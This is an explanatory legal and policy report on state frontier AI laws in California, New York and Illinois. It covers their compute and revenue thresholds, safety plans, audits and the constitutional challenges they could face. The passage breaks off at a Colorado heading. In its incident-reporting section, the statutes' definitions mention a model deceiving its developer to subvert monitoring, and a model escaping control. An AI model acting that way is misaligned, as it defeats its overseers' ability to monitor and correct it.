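# Whether US states may regulate frontier AI models in the absence of federal rules

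## Frontier AI models, three state laws and the missing federal statute

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Three US states have enacted statutes regulating the companies that develop them: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has not enacted one. This report calls these statutes state frontier laws. They govern how a company develops and releases a model, regardless of how people later use it. State laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring software or companion chatbots, are a separate and much larger body of law.

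Whether states may regulate frontier AI models without federal rules is in dispute, partly because "may" has two meanings here. One concerns legal authority. The Constitution gives certain powers to the national government and leaves the rest to the states, so a state starts with wide power over safety and business within its borders. Valid federal law can displace state law on a given subject, which is called preemption. The Constitution also limits what a state may do to interstate commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. Judges decide these questions, and a company that wins in court need not obey the state law it challenged.

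The other meaning is moral. A state frontier law is coercive because a company that ignores it faces penalties. One tradition in political philosophy holds that coercion requires public justification, not just a majority vote. Every member of the public, idealized roughly as someone who reasons well from decent information, must have sufficient reason to accept the law. Americans disagree deeply about what advanced AI will do to them, so perhaps no single national rule could meet that standard, which raises the question of whether a rule for Californians alone could.

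The two answers can differ. A legislature can act within its constitutional powers and still impose a rule that some of its citizens have no good reason to accept. Congress could also displace a state rule that every resident had reason to accept. California's power over public safety therefore does not show that a dissenting Californian ought to accept the state's law, and the law's benefits to Californians are no defense to a claim that federal law displaces it.

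### What makes a model "frontier"

The three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks.

What that number measures is fairly simple. A model of this kind is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how an input turns into an output. Training is the search for good values. The developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its guess about the next fragment with the fragment that really follows, and adjust the weights a little so that later guesses improve. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. All of it comes down to additions and multiplications, and training computation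 is the total number the machines carry out. For the usual design, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments, or tokens. The six is the number of operations per weight for each token, about two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is just under the statutory threshold, while training one with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, just over it. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Thirty thousand such chips would need about 39 days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data.

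The threshold has a federal ancestor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, traces it to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. (CSIS glosses the unit as operations per second, but that is a measure of speed. The statutes count a total.)

The instructions for revising the definition in California's statute, SB 53, give part of the reason for counting computation instead of measuring danger. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computation meets these criteria tolerably well. A company plans how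 many chips it will use, and for how long, before training starts, and an outsider who knows the size of the data center can make a rough estimate. Dangerous capability would be a more relevant criterion, but nobody can measure it before the model exists.

A fixed computation threshold is a convenient proxy, but it sometimes misclassifies models. Better methods let a developer get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the threshold covers a growing number of models that are far behind the best, and the legal category "frontier model" drifts away from its ordinary meaning. California's legislature acknowledged the first problem in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. The California Governor's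 Office (2025) lists the yearly review of the law's definitions among its main features. The Department of Technology must submit its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, though only the legislature can act on them.

Other lawmakers have set different thresholds. New York's legislature first combined the 10^26 figure with a second condition, computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but later adopted California's version. CSIS notes that the European Union uses a lower threshold and can designate smaller models directly.

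All three states count the computation used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that shape a finished model's behavior), so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. California and New York count the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use, which seems to exclude a firm that lightly adapts another company's frontier model.

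Revenue is the other threshold. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a very large company qualifies. California's legislature said in a finding that it wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue indicates which developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, but it has no bearing on how dangerous a model is.

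### One template, three versions

The common template grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS observes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this shutdown requirement, and that the strictest proposals failed everywhere while those closer to existing industry practice became law. These included SB 53, the lighter successor to SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026.

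New York adopted nearly the same rules as California, but through a longer process. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's language. MultiState reports that it also left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

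Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). As of December 2026, only California's statute is in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's most distinctive duties begin a year later.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
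| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California |
| Catastrophic risk | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Large developers, with yearly review | Same | Same, from 2028 |
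| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, and employees can sue | None | Yes, but no right to sue under the act itself |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration and fee | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
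| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney General; the state emergency agency for registration |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plan and audit January 1, 2028 |

The statutes cover only "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. The harm in the table must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that people can readily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not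 count as property damage. These laws do not cover job losses, discrimination, deepfakes or slow harms to many people in separate incidents.

The central duty concerns a safety plan, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". A large frontier developer must write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year. The plan covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, the protection of the weights against theft, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks from unreleased models that the company runs internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can enforce them, because failing to comply with the framework is a violation. The company may change the plan, even to weaken its commitments, provided it publishes the new version with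 a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers such things as intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

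Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Tampering with or theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so even theft by a foreign intelligence service would not otherwise be reportable as a critical safety incident. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery. New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company subject to all three laws must in practice meet the 72-hour deadline.

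The states differ on whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. An employee who sues and wins may recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois copies the prohibition but omits these provisions on lawsuits and adds that its act creates no private right of action, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly presents Illinois's anonymous internal reporting channel as an advance on California, since SB 53 requires the same channel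 of large developers, including the monthly updates. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has some features of its own. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state and authorizes the new office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency, so a company cannot be sure in 2026 that the statute contains all of its future obligations.

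Under all three laws, a state agency can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then comply by meeting the federal standard. In California and New York, this satisfies only the incident-reporting requirements. In Illinois, it satisfies the entire act, provided the federal standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

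### Auditors in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party each year to examine its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer's payment to the auditor cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor whatever access it reasonably needs, including to unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a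 summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on safety plans and transparency but does not certify that a model is safe. A company that follows a permissive plan should pass, while one that follows an ambitious plan badly should not, which may give companies a reason to promise less. Still, the audit fills a gap in the California and New York laws, under which the state learns whether a company follows its plan mostly from the company itself or, in California, from an employee who comes forward.

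Illinois is the first state where a requirement for outside scrutiny survived. CSIS notes that two earlier attempts failed. New York lawmakers included the requirement in an early version of RAISE but removed it after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 gained one in July 2025, but the final text left it out.

Newsom signed two more California AI bills on September 9, 2026. The first, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of "independent verification organizations". By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating them, covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed, as well as procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Designated organizations must report every year on their methods and funding. The second, AB 1405, is chapter 178 of the state's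 2026 statutes, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes it as a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither law is confined to frontier models. SB 813 expressly states that it does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and its author's announcement, from the California State Senate, calls the framework voluntary. SB 813 offers a mild incentive by making the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. California has thus begun to vet auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, while Illinois requires hiring an auditor but holds auditors only to a general standard of "demonstrated competence". Organizations designated by California could end up doing the audits that Illinois requires,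 but neither legislature has provided for that.

### Who has to do what, and what it costs them

The duties fall on few parties, nearly all of them corporations. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that Illinois's act covers. Users of a model, businesses that build products on it, and owners of the data centers where it runs have no duties unless they are also its developer. Employees gain protection and take on no duties.

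Smaller frontier developers must publish the short transparency report, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements. But the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers, so these duties carry no fine for smaller ones. In California, an employee of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation.

The statutes mostly require large companies to document their practices, disclose them and follow them. None requires a license that depends on a model's safety, and none gives an official the power to block a release because a model is dangerous. New York and Illinois come closest by making registration a condition of doing business in the state, though a company can meet it with paperwork and a payment. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement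 on file there and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement must identify the company, its contact persons and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more or did in the past five years.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for repeat violations is 0.6 percent. Penalties can add up across violations, and the statutes do not define what counts as a single violation. Operating without registration costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid assessment. None of the laws provides for a prison term, and only the attorney general can sue for the large penalties. A company determined to defy these laws could afford the penalties, though being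 caught in a false statement about catastrophic risk would presumably hurt it more with customers and investors than with the state.

The cost of compliance is harder to state. Companies must pay for staff time, fees in New York and Illinois, and an auditor in Illinois. They also lose some secrecy, though the legislatures limited that loss by letting them redact trade secrets and material whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and by exempting incident reports from public records laws. In California, where SB 53 imposes no fee, taxpayers pay for its administration, including those who oppose the law.

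The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For a company that was doing so, the law removes the freedom to stop, or to depart quietly from what it had published. A company that published little loses more freedom. Without these laws, companies would still have had safety plans, but they could have written and abandoned them as they chose.

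### The federal position

Congress has passed no statute on the development or release of frontier models. According to the CSIS comparison, which runs through June 2026, the administration opposes state laws of this kind and wants a light national framework to displace them, but its own scheme for giving the government access to new models before release is voluntary. State officials have cited the lack of a federal statute in arguing for their own laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom, when he signed that bill, argued for California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". A year later, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Newsom was still asking for national regulation when he signed SB 813, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting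 new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

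## What the Constitution allows states to do when Congress has not acted

Unlike Congress, a state legislature can pass a safety law without relying on a power listed in the Constitution, as the Tenth Amendment confirms. The law stands unless some other rule of law forbids it. Lawyers call this general authority over health, safety and welfare the police power. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the states had kept the power to pass inspection, quarantine and health laws, and he accepted that such laws would affect commerce in other states.

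A company that challenges an ordinary safety law as arbitrary must show that no rational legislature could have expected the law to do any good. The state need not prove that the danger is real. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI restrictions might provoke, Mark and Scher predict that even a licensing scheme for new models would survive such a challenge.

States' police power covers three increasingly severe measures: the duty to publish a safety plan, the Illinois audit, and a ban on training models above 10^26 operations, which no state has enacted but one could try. Even the ban would resemble existing prohibitions, since many states forbid the sale of horsemeat for people to eat and some forbid fireworks. Whether a state may impose these measures depends on how federal law limits that power.

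### Preemption

Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Sometimes Congress names the state laws it displaces, which lawyers call express preemption. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have expressly preempted, for three years, state rules aimed specifically at the development of AI models, as Andy Jung explains in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

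Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. If Congress regulates a subject thoroughly enough, courts infer that it meant to exclude state regulation. Nuclear power is the standard example. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety. It still upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because the state had an economic reason for it.

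Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a driver could not sue Honda under state law for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

Every form of preemption depends on federal law. Express preemption requires a statute with a preemption clause, field preemption requires federal regulation of the field, and conflict preemption requires a federal law that conflicts with the state's. With no federal statute on frontier models, a preemption challenge has little basis, whether the state requires a published plan, an audit or a halt to training. Federal agencies can preempt state law through rules, but only with authority from Congress. The Supreme Court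 held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), a case about state prosecutions for identity fraud, that the preferences of federal officials are not enough. An executive order or a Federal Trade Commission policy statement therefore cannot preempt state law without statutory authority.

Older federal laws on other subjects could still conflict with a state frontier law in narrow cases. Illinois, for example, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. If some of those documents contained classified information about a model built for the military, federal secrecy law would presumably override the auditor's right to read them. The company could withhold that information but would still have to undergo the rest of the audit. Published plans pose less of a problem because the states let companies redact material whose disclosure would threaten national security.

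Jung thinks a Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell could lead to field preemption because it would have a federal center help agencies develop voluntary best practices. That seems doubtful, since voluntary practices leave room for binding state rules.

### Discrimination against other states

Even when Congress has not acted, however, the Constitution limits what states may do to interstate commerce. The Supreme Court inferred this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, from the clause that gives Congress power over that commerce. Courts enforce the limit unless Congress lifts it by statute.

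At its core, the doctrine forbids protectionism. In *Baldwin v. G. A. F. Seelig* (1935), the Court refused to enforce New York laws that kept out milk from other states unless the farmers who produced it had received the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own farmers. The laws worked like a tariff. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local firms in this way.

The frontier laws apply based on computation and revenue, regardless of where a company is based. California's law falls heavily on Californian companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would be hard to describe as protecting local industry. New York and Illinois are more open to that charge because most of the leading developers have their headquarters elsewhere. But in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a law that displaced only out-of-state companies. Maryland had barred oil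 producers from running gas stations, and it had no oil producers of its own. The Court upheld the ban because other out-of-state companies could still compete to sell gas there.

One clause in New York's act exempts academic research by a college in New York but not by one in, say, New Jersey. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favored charities serving mostly Maine residents, so nonprofit status would not save the clause. The clause matters little in practice, because almost no university can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A court that objected could probably extend the exemption or strike it without changing the duties on companies.

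An audit requirement would be suspect if a state required local auditors, which Illinois does not. A training ban would pass the discrimination test if it applied to everyone, but not if it exempted local laboratories.

### The pork case

A challenger who cannot show discrimination must rely on the rest of the doctrine, where the leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned Proposition 12, a ballot measure that California voters approved in 2018. The measure bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the breeding pigs were kept in spaces too small to lie down, stand up or turn around in. The ban applies even if the pigs were kept outside California.

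California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere initially bore most of the cost of compliance. Two farm organizations sued. They estimated that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2 percent, or more than $13 a pig, and that producers would need to spend $290 million to $348 million on new pig housing. They also alleged that processors cut up each pig and send the parts to many buyers, so farmers who never meant to sell to California would have to comply. They conceded that the law did not discriminate. The lower courts dismissed the case without a trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

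All nine justices rejected the farmers' broadest claim, that the Constitution almost always forbids state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, said the older cases that seemed to support this rule were about protectionist pricing. He added that the rule would invalidate many state laws, since state income taxes, environmental laws and libel laws all change how people behave in other states.

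The farmers' other claim relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have required it to build a $200,000 plant it did not need. The Court struck down the order. Under its test, a law that applies evenly to everyone and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Courts also consider whether the state could achieve as much with less effect on interstate commerce.

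On *Pike*, the justices split over two questions.

| Justices | Can judges weigh benefits like these against costs? | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Generally yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return the case to the lower court |

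California won five to four, but neither of the reasons for its victory on this point had five votes. Six justices thought judges could do the weighing, and five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, accepted the burden but thought no court could compare a moral objection to cruelty with dollars. She wrote that she would otherwise have let the claim proceed. The decision narrowed the doctrine, as the title of the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* indicates, but it did not overrule *Pike*.

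### A law whose costs fall elsewhere

The benefits of frontier laws are easier to weigh than those of Proposition 12, because the laws aim to prevent deaths, injuries and property damage, which courts routinely value in money. A judge who shares Barrett's view might therefore agree to weigh a frontier law, even though Barrett refused to weigh Proposition 12. Such a law could lose some of the protection that a purely moral law has.

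*Pike* also counts local benefits. Suppose a state's law costs developers $50 million a year, and suppose it might prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, spread evenly across the country. California has roughly 12 percent of the population, so its share of the loss would be about $12 billion. The law would repay its cost in benefits to Californians if it lowered the yearly chance of the catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points:

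$50 million ÷ $12 billion ≈ 0.0042

Illinois has roughly 4 percent of the population, so the same law with the same cost would need to lower the chance by about 1.25 percentage points there. These figures are only illustrative, and a law need not break even to survive, since a court applying the test would strike it down only if the burden were *clearly* excessive. But they show the difficulty a judge would face, because nobody can measure whether publishing a safety plan lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 0.4 points or not at all. Judges facing such uncertainty usually defer to the legislature.

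A challenger must also show a substantial burden before a court weighs that burden against the law's benefits, and a duty to publish a plan is unlikely to be one. It does not require a company to change its model or build a separate one for California, and the leading developers were already publishing such plans. The states' requirements differ, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out, but a company that meets the shortest deadline for incident reports will usually meet the others. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), by contrast, Illinois required a different kind of mudguard from Arkansas, so a truck traveling between the two states would have had to stop for two to four hours while workers changed its equipment.

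An audit costs more and is more intrusive. But for a company that spends $500 million a year, a burden on the scale the pork farmers alleged would be about $46 million a year, and an annual compliance audit is unlikely to cost nearly that much. One audit could also satisfy several states if their requirements stayed compatible. If each state required its own auditor and method, there would be a stronger argument that the burden is substantial.

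*Pike* could matter for the training ban, and much would depend on how the ban is worded. A ban on training inside the state would push companies to train elsewhere, which would cost them money. But Gorsuch, joined by three other justices, read *Exxon* to mean that the Constitution protects the interstate market, not a company's preferred way of operating in it.

A ban on *offering* in the state any model trained above the threshold, wherever the training took place, would look more like Proposition 12. Gorsuch thought the pork producers could comply, keep separate herds or leave the California market. For an AI developer, the equivalent of keeping a separate herd would be training a second, smaller model for one state, which would be expensive, but the developer could still leave. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion suggests that, to find a substantial burden, the four dissenters would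 look at whether a law forces compliance even on producers who do not want to sell in the state. If California were too large a market to give up, its ban might shape the models that everyone else gets. Gorsuch objected to this kind of reasoning because it would give voters in small states more power over sales in their own state than voters in large states would have over sales in theirs.

Challengers might try to avoid this dispute by comparing an AI model to a railroad. The Court has been stricter about state rules for trucks and trains because conflicting rules can stop traffic at a border. "Pigs are not trucks or trains", Gorsuch wrote. A model that runs in one data center and answers users in all fifty states at once is more like a transport network than pork is. But a duty to publish a document doesn't stop a model from operating across state lines, so the comparison would help mainly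 against a rule that made the same model lawful in one state and impossible to operate in the next.

### Conduct beyond the border

The 2023 pork decision left room for a limit on state laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which the Court struck down an Illinois corporate takeover law that let state officials block share purchases made entirely in other states between people with no connection to Illinois. Four justices in *Edgar* treated that as a constitutional violation in itself.

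Legal scholars disagree about the source and extent of the limit. Donald Regan argued in the 1980s that the Commerce Clause forbids only protectionism, but that the structure of the Constitution separately stops a state from legislating for other states' territory. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001), defended state regulation of online activity against the charge that it reaches too far, because many accepted state laws also have effects elsewhere. The justices cited both works in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). An AI developer can still make Regan's argument even though the pork producers lost, but Goldsmith and Sykes show how hard it is to win with that argument when the company does business in the state.

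New York's act covers only models with a link to the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that sells access to New Yorkers would struggle to argue that it has no such link. California's definition of a frontier developer has no similar clause, but California courts presume that the state's laws do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so.

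The duty most open to challenge is the confidential risk summary for models that a company uses only internally, since it applies even if the model runs in a Texas data center and no New Yorker uses it. The state would reply that an escaped model, or a cyberattack by one, could do harm in New York. Case law gives this argument some support, because a state may punish acts committed elsewhere if they were intended to cause harm within its borders and did. But this rule is a poor fit for an accident that has not yet happened. An audit requirement has the same problem where it covers internal use.

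A state would have a much weaker case for banning a company from training models in other states. If Illinois fined a Californian company for training a model in Texas, the state's only defense would be that the company also had customers in Illinois. The ban would also be open to an argument Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised in a separate opinion in the pork case, that state economic rules might violate other parts of the Constitution, including the clause that requires states to respect each other's laws.

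### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits states as well as Congress, and it protects against compelled speech as well as censorship. A state law requiring developers to publish a safety plan can therefore also be challenged as compelled speech, regardless of where its costs fall.

Whether a state may require a business to disclose information depends heavily on the kind of speech involved. States often cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.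 Lower courts have extended this lenient test to other purposes, such as public health.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of a state's power to require disclosures. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the clinics would probably win because the notice was about the state's services, not their own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The Court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long allowed.

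A California law required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports would make the companies take positions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and held that the reporting provisions would probably fail that test.

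A safety plan contains both kinds of material. Facts about a company's own conduct, such as how it guards its weights or whom it hires to test a model, resemble the disclosures covered by *Zauderer*. An assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, on a subject where informed people disagree. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary must still organize part of its plan around the state's definition of it, much as X had to describe its practices in the state's categories. But the company chooses its own thresholds and may say in the plan that it thinks the risk is tiny. The plan also concerns how a product behaves, whereas the law in *X Corp.* concerned how a company treats other people's speech.

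Eric Goldman argued in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that disclosure duties on online publishers should receive strict scrutiny, because officials can use the disclosures to pressure publishers into changing their editorial choices. A chatbot's developer could make the same argument if a state used safety plans to influence what the chatbot says. The argument is weaker against rules on cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

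The nearest test so far involves a different California law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. According to Lawfare, the summary must include, among other things, the approximate size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) treats the complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments, even though the law itself is modest.

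On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he treated the disclosures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test between *Zauderer*'s and the one in *X Corp* in strictness. He also found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That falls short of the likelihood of success that such an order requires, and the ruling did not decide the case.

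xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech center at Columbia University, defended the law on the ground that the public needs to know more about systems whose makers control the information about them. The appeal could settle which test applies to AI disclosures in California, and so may matter more to SB 53 than any decision about pork. The frontier laws have one advantage over AB 2013 in this dispute, since they expressly let companies redact trade secrets.

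An audit mainly compels a company to give access to its records rather than to speak. The compelled-speech problem arises when the company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The company can add its own reply, which weakens the First Amendment objection but might not remove it.

The dispute over a training ban is whether training a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers write but not the weights that training produces, because weights are more instructions for a machine than a message to a person. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software that never produced a binding answer. They think a state could probably require a permit before a company releases a model, if the procedure had clear standards and safeguards. Forbidding researchers to publish their methods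 would be far harder to defend. A ban based on the amount of computation is easier to defend, since it applies regardless of the model's output. A state that banned training because it disliked the likely output would lose this advantage.

### The foreign affairs objection

Some opponents of state regulation argue that only the national government may set rules for frontier AI, because it is a matter of national security and competition with China. The Supreme Court has occasionally struck down state laws for interfering with foreign policy. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), it rejected an Oregon inheritance law under which state judges had been passing judgment on communist governments. In a closer parallel, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe in the Nazi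 era. The President had made agreements with Germany and other countries that favored voluntary settlement, and the Court found, by five votes to four, that the law clearly conflicted with federal foreign policy.

*Garamendi* shows that a duty to publish can interfere with diplomacy, but also that a challenger must identify an actual federal policy toward other countries that conflicts with the state's law. State requirements for safety plans and audits regulate companies' conduct and do not require officials to judge a foreign government. An effect on America's competitive position is not enough by itself, because ordinary state taxes and environmental laws affect it too. The objection would be stronger against a training ban in a state that held much of the country's computing power, and stronger still if the ban undermined an agreement the President had made with another country about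 frontier models.

### Colorado's AI Act

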